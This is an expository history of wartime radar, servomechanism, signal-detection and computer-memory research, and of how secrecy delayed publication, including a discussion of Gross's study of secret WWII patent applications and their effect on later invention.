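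Nathaniel Nichols of the Radiation Laboratory turned the circles into a more convenient chart, with the size of G in decibels on one axis and its delay, as an angle, on the other. Doubling the gain adds 6 decibels at every frequency, so the designer can slide the whole curve upward without redrawing it. With K at 20, the curve for the example antenna passes 6 decibels below the danger point. The chart's contours would also show that the antenna exaggerates a wobble of about 4.4 cycles a second by half. The designer could then add a circuit that raises the gain for slow movements to reduce the lag, but leaves it low near 6 cycles a second, where high gain causes trouble.

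### A textbook for a new discipline

Engineers could learn the whole method from *Theory of Servomechanisms* (James, Nichols and Phillips, 1947), volume 25 of the Series. The book covers the mathematics of feedback, motors and error detectors, and the tracking loop of the SCR-584. Its last three chapters deal with noise. A high gain reduces the lag but makes the antenna follow the random jitter of the signal, so the book shows how to calculate the gain that gives the smallest average squared error.

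One chapter, by the mathematician Witold Hurewicz, covers servomechanisms that receive their data in separate pulses instead of continuously. Bissell recognised the chapter's method as the z-transform "in all but name". Engineers later used the z-transform to design controls run by digital computers, which also take measurements at intervals. The problem had arisen in radar before such computers existed.

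Before the war, telephone companies, makers of gunnery equipment and designers of power systems studied feedback separately. Ivan Getting, who led the laboratory's work on automatic tracking, joked in the introduction to *Theory of Servomechanisms* that servo engineers found it nearly as hard to agree on what a servo was as theologians did to agree on sin. Bissell dates the start of a common discipline to the war, when electrical engineers, mechanical engineers and mathematicians had to make all the parts of one weapon work together. Mindell calls the book a canonical text that introduced a generation of engineers to the subject, and quotes Bissell's judgement that it was "perhaps the most influential of all the American publications of the 1940s".

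The book was only one of the discipline's sources. MIT's *The First Dozen Control Books in English* lists it ninth by date, after Hall's thesis and two 1945 books by Hendrik Bode and LeRoy MacColl of Bell Laboratories. German engineers developed related methods independently. In Britain, a wartime committee, the Servo Panel, shared techniques among its members, several of whom later helped universities set up courses, according to the University of Cambridge's *The Development of Control Engineering in Britain*. Even if the Radiation Laboratory had published nothing, engineers would have had control textbooks by the end of the 1940s.

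The British case also shows how a good textbook could make published research easier to use. Bissell found that the gun-control engineers at Metropolitan-Vickers, a large electrical company, seem not to have known Nyquist's test until well into the 1940s. Nyquist had published it in an open journal in 1932, but in a paper about telephone amplifiers. Volume 25 presented the test alongside a worked example of a radar antenna, so a mechanical engineer could see what it was for. Nichols took the methods into industry as director of research at the Taylor Instrument Companies.

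### Telling an echo from noise

Lawson and Uhlenbeck (1950), in *Threshold Signals*, volume 24 of the Series, pointed out that a receiver's noise limits what an observer can detect only because time is short. Given unlimited time, an observer could measure the average level as accurately as they liked and notice the slightest rise. With limited time, the observer has to bet on whether an echo is there.

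James Lawson and his colleagues ran experiments on this principle. They showed an artificial echo at one of six positions on a radar screen and moved it at random, for example every three seconds. An observer guessed where it was each time. They subtracted the successes expected from luck and plotted the rest against the strength of the echo, calling the result a betting curve. They could then define the threshold signal as, say, the strength at which the observer guessed right nine times out of ten.

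Repeated pulses make a weak echo easier to detect for the same reason that averaging helped Dicke's receiver. The echo appears in the same place each time while the noise changes, so averaging N pulses divides the random fluctuation by √N. Suppose the noise fluctuates by 10 units and an echo adds 2. With one pulse, the echo is lost in the noise. With 100 pulses, the average fluctuates by only 1 unit, so the 2-unit echo stands out. The eye and the glowing screen do some of this averaging without extra equipment.

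For weak echoes, the rise on the screen is proportional to the power of the echo, so averaging 100 pulses lets an operator find an echo with a tenth of the power. Echo power falls with the fourth power of distance, so the range is multiplied by the fourth root of 10, an increase of about 80 percent.

In principle, a radar can do better by adding the echoes before the detector, the part of the receiver that keeps a wave's strength but discards its timing. One hundred echo waves in step add up to 100 times the voltage, while the noise voltage grows only tenfold, so the ratio of echo power to noise power improves a hundredfold instead of tenfold. Dwight North of RCA Laboratories reached this conclusion during the war in a report later printed as *An Analysis of the factors which determine signal/noise discrimination in pulsed-carrier systems* (North, 1963), and warned of serious practical difficulties.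 One is keeping the waves in step. At a wavelength of 10 centimetres, an aircraft that moves 2.5 centimetres closer shortens the round trip by half a wavelength, and its new echo cancels the old one.

*Threshold Signals* deals mainly with the Radiation Laboratory's own wartime research. It was planned as a critical account of the whole subject, but its preface, dated November 1949, explains that the writers had "no convenient access" to much of the work in progress elsewhere. The free exchange within the cleared community had ended when the staff scattered, and open publication had not yet replaced it.

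Publication also made the book available to military rivals of the United States. A. P. Sivers edited a Russian translation, *Пороговые сигналы* (Сиверс, 1952), which came out two years after the original, during the Korean War. The preface recommended the material to engineers who designed radio receivers. It also complained that the American authors had ignored Soviet science, and the editor added references to make up for it.

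### The matched filter and the theory of prediction

North's report also showed receiver designers which filter makes a known pulse stand out most clearly from noise. Suppose the receiver takes three readings of a pulse whose expected heights are 1, 3 and 1, and each reading has a random error of 1 unit. Adding the readings gives a signal of 5 and an error of √3, a ratio of 2.9. But the middle reading contains more signal for the same noise, so it should get more weight. If the receiver multiplies each reading by its expected height before adding, the signal is 1 + 9 + 1 = 11, the error is √11, and the ratio rises to 3.3, the highest that any set of weights can give.

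A filter that does this continuously is called a matched filter. The best signal-to-noise ratio it can reach depends on the pulse's total energy, not its shape. A radar whose transmitter cannot produce a short, very powerful pulse can therefore send a long, weak, complicated one, which the filter compresses into a short, sharp pulse.

North's report was dated 25 June 1943 and classified, and it became readily available only when an engineering journal reprinted it in July 1963. Blake (1963), in *Preface to North paper*, called it a basic reference for current research that engineers could not otherwise obtain. But the central idea was in print by 1946, when John Van Vleck and David Middleton published a version of their own report in a physics journal. They had written that report in May 1944 at the Harvard laboratory that worked on jamming radar. The British mathematician Woodward, in *Theory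 of Radar Information*, credited them with the result. *Threshold Signals* cited both reports in 1950 and used North's method for some of its calculations, so secrecy cannot explain the whole twenty-year delay, and apparently nobody had arranged to print North's report for much of that time.

Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at MIT, worked on predicting the paths of aircraft for anti-aircraft fire. A shell takes many seconds to reach its target, so the gunner has to aim at where the aircraft will be. Wiener began the work under a government contract in December 1940, with the engineer Julian Bigelow. Their first predictor followed smooth curves well, but Mindell recounts that a sharp corner in the path made it oscillate violently. They turned to statistics instead.

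The principle can be illustrated with separate readings. Suppose a quantity varies around an average, and the correlation between one reading and the next is 0.8. The best simple forecast of the next departure from the average is 0.8 times the present one, with a typical error of √(1 − 0.8²), or 60 percent of the quantity's normal variation. Wiener solved the much harder problem of forecasting a continuous signal mixed with noise, using its entire past. His method could also estimate the signal's present value, which made it a general theory of filtering.

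Bissell reports that attempts to apply the prototype predictor failed, and Mindell judges that a simpler Bell Laboratories design performed about as well. The theory behind the predictor lasted much longer. Wiener set it out in a classified report of 1 February 1942, which was published as a book in 1949. In the Soviet Union, Andrei Kolmogorov had openly published a theory of prediction for readings taken at separate moments in 1941, but few Western engineers would have seen it.

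### Pulse circuits and computer memory

A radar has to turn a delay into a distance. In one common method, a voltage starts to rise at a steady rate when the transmitter fires, and a second circuit produces a pulse when the voltage reaches a chosen level. If the voltage rises by 1 volt per microsecond, a setting of 61 volts marks a delay of 61 microseconds, or a range of about 10,000 yards. A 1 percent error in the rate of rise causes an error of 100 yards at that range. For better accuracy, a crystal oscillator can mark every 2,000 yards, so that the rising voltage measures only the distance past the last mark. The same 1 percent error then causes an error of at most 20 yards.

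*Waveforms* and *Electronic Time Measurements*, volumes 19 and 20 of the Series, explained how to build such circuits. They also covered counters, which physicists had used before the war to count particles. The basic unit of a counter is a pair of tubes connected so that only one conducts at a time. Each incoming pulse switches which tube conducts, and the pair sends out one pulse for every two it receives. Ten pairs in a row count to 1,024. An electronic computer needs much the same circuits, because it also represents numbers by pulses and has to produce, count and route those pulses at exact times.

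Computers also needed memory, and a device used in radar could provide it. Hills and buildings return strong echoes that can hide an aircraft. Because these echoes are almost identical from one pulse to the next, a radar can store one set, subtract it from the next and display mainly what has moved. This requires delaying each set by about a thousandth of a second. An electrical signal would travel up to 300 kilometres in that time, but sound in mercury travels only about 1.45 metres. Engineers therefore used a quartz crystal to turn the signal into sound at one end of a tube of mercury, and a second crystal to turn it back at the other.

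J. Presper Eckert, an engineer at the University of Pennsylvania, had worked on mercury delay lines for radar during the war. He realised that if a circuit cleaned up the pulses leaving the delay line and sent them back to the start, they would circulate for as long as the power stayed on. With pulses a microsecond apart, a line with a delay of one thousandth of a second could hold about 1,000 binary digits and needed only a few vacuum tubes, whereas storing the digits in pairs of vacuum tubes would have taken about 2,000. But the computer had to wait for the right digit to come out.

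John von Neumann described a computer with this kind of memory in a report of June 1945, which circulated widely among people interested in computing. Maurice Wilkes read it in 1946 and built a computer called the EDSAC at Cambridge University, using mercury tubes about a metre and a half long. Thomas Gold, who had worked on delay lines for the British Navy's radar, helped him design the tubes. The EDSAC ran its first program in May 1949.

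A rival form of memory also came from radar. Frederic Williams, a British radar engineer, wrote or co-wrote three chapters of the two volumes, according to Knight's list of contents. He visited the United States in 1945 and 1946 in connection with the books, and learned about experiments there that stored radar echoes as spots of electric charge on the screen of a cathode-ray tube. The charge leaked away in a fraction of a second, but back in Britain Williams found that a circuit could read each spot and rewrite it before it faded. Unlike a delay line, the tube let a computer read any spot almost at once. Williams and Tom Kilburn used one as the memory of a small computer at Manchester, which ran its first program in June 1948.

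Volume 19 has chapters on storage tubes and delay lines, but it came out in 1949, too late to help anyone design the first memories of either kind. Eckert, Gold and Williams had learned the techniques in secret radar work or through the contacts it gave them. Williams got one idea through the work of writing the books, before they were published.

### From report to print

For the four volumes, the table counts from the end of 1945, when the laboratory's research stopped and general declassification took place.

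| Work | Report or research complete | Open publication | Approximate gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hall's thesis on servomechanisms | 1943 | 1946 | 3 years |
| *Theory of Servomechanisms* | End of 1945 | 1947 | 2 years |
| Van Vleck and Middleton's report on detection | May 1944 | 1946 | 2 years |
| *Waveforms* and *Electronic Time Measurements* | End of 1945 | 1949 | 4 years |
| *Threshold Signals* | End of 1945 | 1950 | 5 years |
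| Wiener's report on prediction | February 1942 | 1949 | 7 years |
| North's report on detection | June 1943 | July 1963 | 20 years |

The delay probably did the least harm in control engineering, where readers could choose among several books published within a few years of one another. *Theory of Servomechanisms* also made some of Wiener's ideas public two years before his own book appeared. Ralph Phillips, one of its editors, had taken the lead in applying those ideas at the Radiation Laboratory, as Mindell notes, while engineers at the nearby Servomechanisms Laboratory did not use them for most of the war.

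The seven-year delay in publishing Wiener's 1942 report favoured people who had held clearances. Claude Shannon of Bell Laboratories had worked on prediction for anti-aircraft guns and knew the report. When he published his mathematical theory of communication in 1948, he acknowledged a large debt to it. Outsiders could not buy the report until 1949, a year after Shannon's paper appeared.

The twenty-year delay in publishing North's work did less harm than its length suggests, because others had published the main result by 1946. But the matched filter still did not become common knowledge. In *This Week's Citation Classic*, George Turin (1983) recalled that people at the Hughes Aircraft Company knew little about it when he joined in 1956, after studying communication theory at MIT. By then the Cold War had brought new secrecy. Turin had come from MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, where almost all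 the work was classified, and several groups were struggling separately to build the same kind of filter because security rules restricted what they could tell one another.

Turin wrote a two-volume report for Hughes, and the second volume was classified. A few years later, when an editor asked him for an introductory article, much of the material had been released, and he published a survey in 1960. By 1983 more than 100 publications had cited it. Turin said that little in it was original, and thought people cited it because it was the first survey in the open literature to bring the scattered work together.

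## What stayed secret or unpublished after 1945

The Radiation Laboratory Series explained how to detect aircraft by radar but omitted HARP, a material the laboratory had developed for radar camouflage. Alfred Loomis, who headed OSRD's radar division, wrote in 1946 that the Series left HARP out "for security reasons". His note is in the National Defense Research Committee's *Summary Technical Report* on radar, which was itself secret.

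A coating can cancel a radar echo if it is a quarter of a wavelength thick. The wave that reflects from the metal underneath travels half a wavelength further than the one that reflects from the surface, so the two are out of step and cancel, provided that they are about equally strong. At a wavelength of 10 centimetres this would normally take a coating 2.5 centimetres thick, which is impractical on an aircraft. But radio waves travel more slowly, and so have a shorter wavelength, in a material that responds strongly to electric and magnetic fields. Physicists measure these responses by the dielectric constant and the permeability:

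thickness ≈ wavelength ÷ (4 × √(dielectric constant × permeability))

If the two multiply to 100, the coating needs to be only 0.25 centimetres thick. HARP was a way of raising both values artificially.

The services kept most other research on defeating radar secret for longer. Some records with few military secrets also took decades to reach the public.

### Radar countermeasures

Soon after Pearl Harbor, the Army and Navy asked the NDRC to work on ways to defeat enemy radar. The NDRC set up the Radio Research Laboratory under Frederick Terman, an electrical engineer from Stanford. It began at MIT as an offshoot of the Radiation Laboratory and moved to Harvard in 1942. At its peak in 1944 it had 810 staff, about a fifth as many as the Radiation Laboratory. Price (1985), in *The Evolution of Electronic Warfare Equipment and Techniques in the USA*, put its spending at $15 million over four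 years and credited its engineers with more than 150 pieces of equipment.

The first official account for the public was the Joint Board on Scientific Information Policy's *Electronics Warfare* (1945). It explained that a radar's transmissions reveal its presence, and that a set with a range of 70 miles could be detected from well over 100. A radar is also easy to jam because its echo is faint. At twice the distance, the echo is one-sixteenth as strong, but a jamming signal from the aircraft is a quarter as strong because it travels only one way. A small transmitter tuned to the radar's frequency can therefore hide the aircraft that carries it.

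Aircrews also dropped strips of metal foil, known as chaff. A strip about half a wavelength long resonates with the radar wave and returns a strong echo, and a bundle weighing less than two ounces looked like a bomber on the screen. The German Würzburg radar worked at about 560 MHz, so the right length for it was:

300 ÷ 560 ÷ 2 ≈ 0.27 metres

Both methods depend on knowing the enemy's frequencies, and an enemy who knows which frequencies a jammer covers can switch to others. A radar usually still works after its design becomes public, but a jammer may not. The Joint Board's related reason for the secrecy was that countermeasures had been unusually close to military operations and intelligence.

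Price called the Joint Board's account "limited, superficial and mainly self-congratulatory". That is harsh on a short booklet for journalists, but nobody could have built a jammer from it. A few accounts were more technical. The government's catalogue listed a long report by the countermeasures division from December 1945 (Office of Scientific Research and Development, 1945) as "no longer confidential" but offered no copies. Radio-Craft's *Anti Radar Equipment* (1946) revealed some details of a General Electric jammer. In 1947 the Harvard staff published their general theory of high-frequency radio in two volumes, *Very High-Frequency Techniques*. Any radio engineer could use such material, since the laboratory had built receivers that tuned to frequencies up to 100 times higher than prewar commercial sets could.

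Most of the rest went to the armed services. As the Harvard laboratory closed, its staff wrote final reports and handed several complete projects, with their equipment and documents, to Army and Navy laboratories. In the same months, the Radiation Laboratory's authors were writing for a commercial publisher. The last big Harvard project was Elephant, a 600-to-700-watt ship's jammer for use against microwave radar. The Navy tested it successfully at sea, then kept it as a prototype because no potentially hostile navy had microwave radar. American work on countermeasures almost stopped, but the services stored much of the equipment in case they needed it again.

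According to Price, the main details stayed classified until the 1960s and 1970s. At least one document stayed classified much longer. A committee finished the Naval Research Laboratory's *Catalog of Antijamming Methods and Devices* (1946) in September 1945, but the Navy did not release it until August 1998. Methods from 1945 are unlikely to have still needed protection by then, so probably nobody had reviewed the document for a long time. Even after the services lifted the secrecy, nobody wrote a full history of the subject until Price did in 1985, with money from an association of electronic warfare specialists.

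### OSRD's summary reports

The *Summary Technical Report* ran to about 70 volumes, and Vannevar Bush said in 1953 that it was open only to authorised people. The radar division needed only three volumes, because the Series covered most of its work. The submarine warfare division filled more than twenty. Bush and James Conant, the NDRC's chairman, explained that that division's research was still largely classified and interested fewer people.

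One of the radar volumes covered military sets for aircraft, and another was a bibliography of about 2,000 reports. The remaining volume was classified Secret because some of its chapters were Secret. It combined four chapters on HARP with a history of the Radiation Laboratory's founding and organisation, so a reader without a clearance could see neither. Much of that history can't have been sensitive, since DuBridge published his own account of the laboratory in the same year. The committee that cleared the Series had avoided this problem by removing doubtful subjects from the outlines, so the rest of each book could be published.

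Individual reports often came out sooner. Readers of Lowry's 1947 index could order microfilm or photostat copies of the reports it listed. Those reports included Norbert Wiener's 1942 report on prediction, so outsiders who knew about it could buy a copy before Claude Shannon published his theory of communication in 1948. Wiener's theory therefore stopped being secret before his book came out in 1949.

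Reports on the proximity fuze stayed closed to the public. The fuze was a small radio set in the nose of a shell, bomb or rocket that set off the explosive near the target. Price reported that gunners needed an average of 156 shells with the fuze to bring down a German flying bomb, compared with about 2,800 of the older kind. After German troops captured a store of the shells in late 1944, engineers at Wright Field, an Army Air Forces base in Ohio, took two weeks to build a jammer that made the fuzes go off early, which the developers had thought nobody could do. To test it, gunners fired about 1,600 live shells, one at a time, slightly to one side of a bomber carrying the jammer.

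The fuze was easy to jam, which was a good reason to hide how it worked. Weiss and White (1952), in *A Catalog of OSRD Reports*, listed the fuze reports that were still Secret seven years after the war, which authorised people could borrow for two weeks. Some titles suggest that far more was classified than necessary. One report was on an exercise to familiarise the staff of a test site with loading and firing rounds.

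The cover sheet of this catalogue cites a 2 August 1960 memo from the Secretary of Defense as the authority for its release. The Library of Congress received the *Summary Technical Report* that year, along with other newly declassified records, according to its *The Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD) Collection*. The summaries had therefore been closed to the public for about 14 years. Even then they were not easy to use, because the library's card catalogue and about 200 finding aids did not fully describe the collection.

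### Guerlac's history of the laboratory

Henry Guerlac, a historian of science, joined the Radiation Laboratory in 1943 to write its history, with access to its records. In 1946 Loomis expected Little, Brown to publish it with the other volumes of OSRD's official history. An archive holds a draft, Guerlac (1947), *History of radar in World War II*, and a shorter edition. But for 40 years the full text existed only as loose pages in a few libraries, until the American Institute of Physics and Tomash Publishers published it in 1987. It was 1,255 pages long and cost $110.

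In 1953 DuBridge explained that there was no means of publishing Guerlac's history. The radar engineer Merrill Skolnik reported in The Scientist that inventors had feared for their patents. These two explanations probably refer to different times. Little, Brown published another OSRD history, Irvin Stewart's account of the agency's administration, in 1948, so there was a way to publish Guerlac's book soon after he wrote it. By 1953 OSRD had been closed for more than five years and could no longer arrange or pay for the publication of a very long book. An objection over patents in the late 1940s could have delayed the history until after OSRD closed.

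Skolnik named no inventors and wrote four decades later, but the explanation is plausible. American patent law at the time gave priority to the first inventor, and thousands of wartime microwave patent applications were still undecided. Unlike a technical book, a history could hardly describe a circuit without saying who had designed it and when.

Secrecy may also have delayed the publication of Guerlac's *Radar in World War II*. The American Institute of Physics's catalogue entry describes the published text as uncut and "now declassified", but does not specify which passages had been classified or when officials released them. The patent objection has better support because Skolnik named it as the cause, but the manuscript may also have needed clearance.

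### Atomic research

On 12 August 1945, three days after the bombing of Nagasaki, the War Department released a technical account of the atomic bomb project by Henry Smyth, a physicist at Princeton. Quist's *Security Classification of Information* describes the rules for what it could contain. The information had to help readers understand the project or be useful to scientists. Competent scientists also had to know it already or be able to work it out. It also had to have no real bearing on making bombs, or be something that 15 people in a well-equipped college laboratory could discover within a year. The report could not include details of the bomb's construction.

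That November General Leslie Groves, the head of the project, asked Richard Tolman and six other scientists how much more information he should release. They accepted that there were probably good reasons for close control if war was likely within five or ten years, but thought that such control would badly weaken the country over twenty years. John Manley, a Los Alamos physicist who helped run the resulting system, described their recommendations in *Physics Today* in 1950. The group wanted immediate release for medical research, general-purpose instruments, the chemistry of fluorine and the elementary theory of chain reactors. The release of other subjects, such as theories of a weapon's efficiency, would depend on international events. Weapon designs, stockpiles and production figures were to stay secret until the threat of atomic war had really fallen.

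Reviewers had released about 500 documents by the end of 1946. Many scientists outside the Manhattan Project thought this insignificant, according to the Department of Energy's *Smyth and Tolman Committee Reports*. The Tolman Committee's own reports stayed classified until the 1970s, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tolman Reports on Declassification Now Online*.

By then Congress had passed the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which created a category called restricted data. It covered all information on making or using atomic weapons, producing the material for them, or using that material to generate power. This information was secret unless the new Atomic Energy Commission decided that publishing it would not harm national defence. For other wartime research, Truman had ordered officials in 1945 to release as much as security allowed.

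The commission continued to release documents. In 1947 its reviewers examined about 1,200 and recommended more than 1,000 for declassification. But before a scientific result could be published, the law required a judgement that it would never help a rival, and it was hard to be sure of that.

### Secrecy returns

Tolman's committee had advised Groves in January 1946 to declassify a few whole fields of research, so that reviewers would not have to check every paper. Officials did not recognise any unclassified fields until September 1948. Manley blamed a postwar "panicky attitude" toward anything connected with the atom. By 1950, he wrote, considerable parts of biology, chemistry, mathematics, medicine, metallurgy and physics were advancing under secrecy imposed by law.

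Military electronics research also became secret again. A Navy captain, F. R. Furth, had told scientists at MIT in June 1944 that radar research must continue after the war to prepare for the next "sneak attack". According to Wikipedia's *MIT Radiation Laboratory*, MIT's new Lincoln Laboratory took over some of the Radiation Laboratory's functions in 1951. George Turin worked at Lincoln, where research was largely classified, before he joined Hughes. The Series recorded what engineers knew in 1945, and no similar set of books followed for the research of the 1950s.

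The Patent Office cancelled most of its wartime secrecy orders on inventions at the end of 1945, but kept the power to issue new ones. Congress made this power permanent in the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951. The penalties stayed the same, at up to two years in prison and a $10,000 fine (Gross, 2022, *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*). Unlike the wartime law, the Act allowed inventors to appeal and limited each order to one year, though the agency that had asked for the order could renew it.

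In August 1945, some officials in charge of the wartime orders worried that a peacetime version would lead inventors to hide their inventions and slow technical progress. But the government has used the Act much more sparingly than it used the wartime law. From 2005 to 2015, the Patent Office issued 1,171 orders for 5.8 million applications, or about one in 5,000, compared with roughly one in 25 during the war.

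### Did military value or civilian use decide what came out?

The government may have released research because its military value had fallen, or because civilians had a lot to gain from it. The table compares these explanations with what happened. Its ratings of military value and civilian use are rough judgements about the first years after the war.

| Research | Military value | Civilian use | Release |
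|---|---|---|---|
| Microwave radar techniques | High | Wide | Mostly 1945–51 |
| Fluorine chemistry | Some | Wide | Recommended for immediate release in 1945 |
| Proximity fuzes | High | Little | Many reports still secret until 1960 |
| Radar jamming | Low at first, but likely to return | Little | Main details in the 1960s and 1970s |
| Atomic power | High | Potentially wide | Restricted by law in 1946 |

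Falling military value explains little about which wartime research was published and which stayed secret. Microwave radar was still essential to the armed services when the books about it came out, and a Soviet publisher translated *Threshold Signals* during the Korean War. Jamming equipment had much less immediate use after Germany and Japan surrendered, but its details stayed secret for decades.

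Civilian use is a better explanation, and officials gave it themselves. Bush and Conant were glad that microwave research would not go into "intellectual cold storage" to await military uses, and expected the work to benefit industry, transport, communications and science. The Joint Board on Scientific Information Policy gave peacetime radar its own chapter in its 1945 report. Tolman's committee wanted to release fluorine chemistry because it mattered so much to industry.

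Atomic power shows that research with civilian uses could still stay secret. The people who wrote the 1946 Act said in its opening section that atomic energy might have great peacetime value, but they still restricted the information needed to produce power. The same materials could fuel a reactor or a bomb, so it was hard to release information about one without the other. With radar, officials could publish the design of a receiver and hold back a method for jamming it.

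Neither explanation accounts for the delay of the history chapters in the secret radar volume or of Guerlac's book, since both had little military value. A rule about whole volumes delayed the chapters, and a dispute over patents most likely delayed the book.

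## What the delay cost: 11,000 secret patent applications

Secret inventions are easier to trace than the papers scientists would have written if radar research had been open. During the war, the US Patent Office ordered applicants to keep more than 11,000 patent applications secret, and surviving government files identify about three-quarters of them. In a 2023 study in *Management Science*, Gross, an economist at Duke University, used those files to estimate the effects of this secrecy. He found that long secrecy reduced later invention, but only invention related to the patents of companies and individuals without OSRD research contracts.

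### How an application became secret

Congress first let the Patent Office keep inventions secret in 1917, and it renewed the law on 1 July 1940. The Commissioner of Patents could now withhold a patent and forbid the inventor to disclose the invention if publication might be "detrimental to the public safety or defense". At first, an inventor who disobeyed risked losing only the patent. In August 1941 Congress added fines and prison terms, and barred Americans from applying for patents abroad without permission. In 1942 it extended the law to the end of the war.

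Each application went first to one of 65 examining divisions, which specialised by subject. If the division's chief examiner thought an application concerned national defence, it went to a special office, where staff from the War Department, OSRD and the agencies in charge of war production and petroleum could read it. One reviewer at the War Production Board asked whether the invention had a direct bearing on the war and whether the enemy could use the information.

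Imposing secrecy was much easier than lifting it. One agency's recommendation was enough for a secrecy order, and the applicant could not appeal. All four agencies had to agree to cancel an order early, and getting their agreement took two to six months. Paul Stoutenburgh wrote to Vannevar Bush in April 1945 that the natural tendency was to "play it safe" and leave the order alone.

Applicants could offer a secret invention to the government and seek payment once they had a patent. In *The Consequences of Invention Secrecy*, an earlier version of the study, Gross (2019) counted 5,078 such offers by March 1945 but only a handful of claims for payment, most of which failed. Obeying a secrecy order could also endanger patent rights abroad, as when an American order stopped the National Cash Register company from pursuing its application in Britain.

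The Patent Office issued 918 secrecy orders up to the end of 1941 and 3,508 in 1943, the peak year. By 14 June 1945 the total was 11,182. On average, one in every 25 wartime applications received an order, but the rate was far higher in electronics. In the broad category of computers and communications, which included radar, the office made between a quarter and a third of the applications from 1942 to 1944 secret. In the narrower radar class, the share reached 61 percent in one year.

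### The mass release

On 30 August 1945 a new commissioner, Casper Ooms, met the agencies to discuss removing the orders quickly. The War Department wanted some inventions to stay secret, so the officials allowed 90 days to list exceptions. The same day, Ooms signed a General Rescinding Order that would cancel all the other orders on 30 November. OSRD had ensured that patents from the atomic bomb project would stay secret. Fewer than 800 orders remained at the end of the year, most of them on atomic energy. Two applications on cryptography stayed secret until 2000.

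Some officials at the meeting also argued that releasing inventions such as radio and radar to civilians in peacetime would help the military, because civilians would find and fix the faults before the armed forces needed the equipment again.

After the release, the inventors could describe their work, sell it and apply for patents abroad. Their applications stayed private until the Patent Office finished examining them and granted the patents, as with any other application.

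### Comparing long secrecy with short

Researchers usually measure follow-on invention by counting how often later patents cite an earlier one. A simple count would be misleading here because reviewers chose important inventions to keep secret. Later patents cited these inventions more than one and a half times as often as typical patents from the same year and technical class, which would make secrecy appear to have increased follow-on invention.

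The mass release offered a way around this. An order on an application from July 1940 could last more than five years, while an order on one from June 1945 lasted five months at most. The end of the war set the date of release, whatever the invention was worth. Gross therefore measured the gap between secret and open patents of the same class and year, and looked at how it changed:

effect of shorter secrecy = (secret − open, filed in 1945) − (secret − open, filed in 1940)

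If secret patents were more important than open ones by the same amount in both years, the subtraction removes that difference. Gross also separated out 13,131 patents that reviewers had considered and left open. He excluded patents from the atomic bomb project because the mass release did not cover them and they typically took 10 to 12 years to be granted.

The table gives his estimates. The last two columns show, in percentage points, how much the chance of at least one later citation changed for secret patents compared with those filed in 1940.

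| Year filed | Extra wait for a grant | Change for owners without OSRD contracts | Change for OSRD contractors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1940 | 2.5 years | – | – |
| 1941 | 2.3 years | +2.6 | −5.0 |
| 1942 | 1.3 years | +4.8 | −1.6 |
| 1943 | 0.8 years | +8.6 | −4.0 |
| 1944 | 0.4 years | +6.9 | −2.4 |
| 1945 | 0.2 years | +12.9 | −1.6 |

A secrecy order roughly doubled the wait for a patent on applications filed in 1940, which otherwise took a little over two years. By 1945 an ordinary application took about four years, so a few months of secrecy hardly changed when the patent was granted.

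Among owners without contracts, shorter secrecy was associated with more follow-on invention. About 86 percent of this group's patents were eventually cited, so a rise of 12.9 points is a relative increase of about 15 percent. Only this group's figures for 1943 and 1945 are statistically distinguishable from zero. None of the contractors' figures are, and Gross found no clear effect when he combined the two groups.

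Several checks support the result. Patents that reviewers considered but left open show no such pattern. Neither do companies' citations of their own earlier patents, which is expected because a company already knew its own secrets. The result also holds when Gross leaves out guns, ammunition and explosives. The share of reviewed applications that were made secret rose from about 25 percent in 1941 to 40 percent in 1945. This is evidence against another possible explanation, that reviewers became choosier as the war went on, making the secret patents of 1945 better than those of 1940.

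The secrecy orders probably differed less in length than the filing dates suggest. In the surviving OSRD forms, reviewers reached the 1940 applications an average of 2.4 years after filing, so many of the orders on them lasted closer to three years than five. However, the forms begin in 1942, so they omit any earlier reviews.

### A missing generation of inventions

Temporary secrecy could reduce later citations in two ways. People might forget the invention altogether, or the secrecy might prevent only the improvements they would have made in the first few years. To tell these apart, Gross sorted the citations by the time between the secret application and the citing one.

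When a patent's owner had no contract, longer secrecy meant fewer follow-on inventions in the years just after the original. The chance of a citation from a patent filed three years later was 23 points higher for secret patents from 1945 than for those from 1940. The gap was 19 points at four years and 7 points at ten, when it was no longer statistically significant. At twenty years there was no gap. Later inventors were apparently as ready to build on inventions that had been secret for a long time as on those released quickly.

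The evidence for this missing generation has a serious gap. The Patent Office began printing citations on patents only in February 1947. An application from 1943 typically became a patent in 1946, so its citations weren't printed. As a result, the record of citations to a secret invention of 1940 is nearly blank for the years when the missing inventions should have appeared. Open patents from 1940 have the same gap, so it doesn't automatically create a difference between the two groups, but it leaves few citations to compare. De Rassenfosse, Pellegrino and Raiteri (2023) similarly object in *Do Patents Enable Disclosure?* that the study cannot follow the flow of knowledge while the orders were in force or immediately afterwards.

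Gross tried to fill the gap by tracing new words in patent titles, which are available for every year. He found 1,143 word stems that first appeared in the title of a wartime application. Nearly 100 of them, including "radar" and "penicillin", came from secret applications. Among owners without contracts, new terms from the secret applications of 1940 spread less than terms from open ones, but this shortfall did not appear for 1943 and 1944. The result agrees with the citations but rests on very few terms.

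### Why war contractors seem to have escaped

OSRD's contractors, which included Bell Laboratories, General Electric, Westinghouse and Du Pont, made up only 0.2 percent of patent owners in the 1940s but held 60 to 80 percent of the secret patents throughout the war. The measured loss of citations therefore affects a minority of the inventions.

Gross suggests that OSRD's contractors could share inventions that others had to keep secret. The Patent Office could modify a secrecy order to let the owner tell named, reliable people about an invention to develop or manufacture it, and OSRD's contractors could ask permission to inform military suppliers. NBER's *WWII Policy Kept Patents Secret, Slowed Innovation* (2019), a summary of the earlier version, states that contractors sometimes, and perhaps often, received this permission.

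Two industries had broader arrangements. A representative of the petroleum agency told the August 1945 meeting that strict secrecy would have hampered the oil industry "enormously", so it had worked out general permits for exchanging information. In synthetic rubber, Standard Oil of New Jersey and the four big rubber companies had been fighting over patents, but twelve days after Pearl Harbor they agreed to exchange technical information and license one another's patents.

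Gross (2019) tested whether companies in the rubber agreement used one another's secrets by measuring how closely the wording of later rubber patents resembled those companies' secret patents. Late in the war, the members' patents became more similar to the secret ones, relative to outsiders' patents. This is consistent with members reading and using one another's secrets, much as radar laboratories did within the cleared community.

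Sharing is only one possible explanation. Contractors were mostly large companies with the government as a customer, so they could keep developing an invention they could not sell to anyone else. The Radiation Laboratory Series may also have helped by explaining the techniques behind some contractors' patents soon after the war.

Outsiders may still have lost something to secrecy, despite the contractors' result. Gross sorted patents by who owned the secret invention, not by who might have improved it. If Westinghouse built on a General Electric secret that a small radio company never heard of, the patent would still count as cited.

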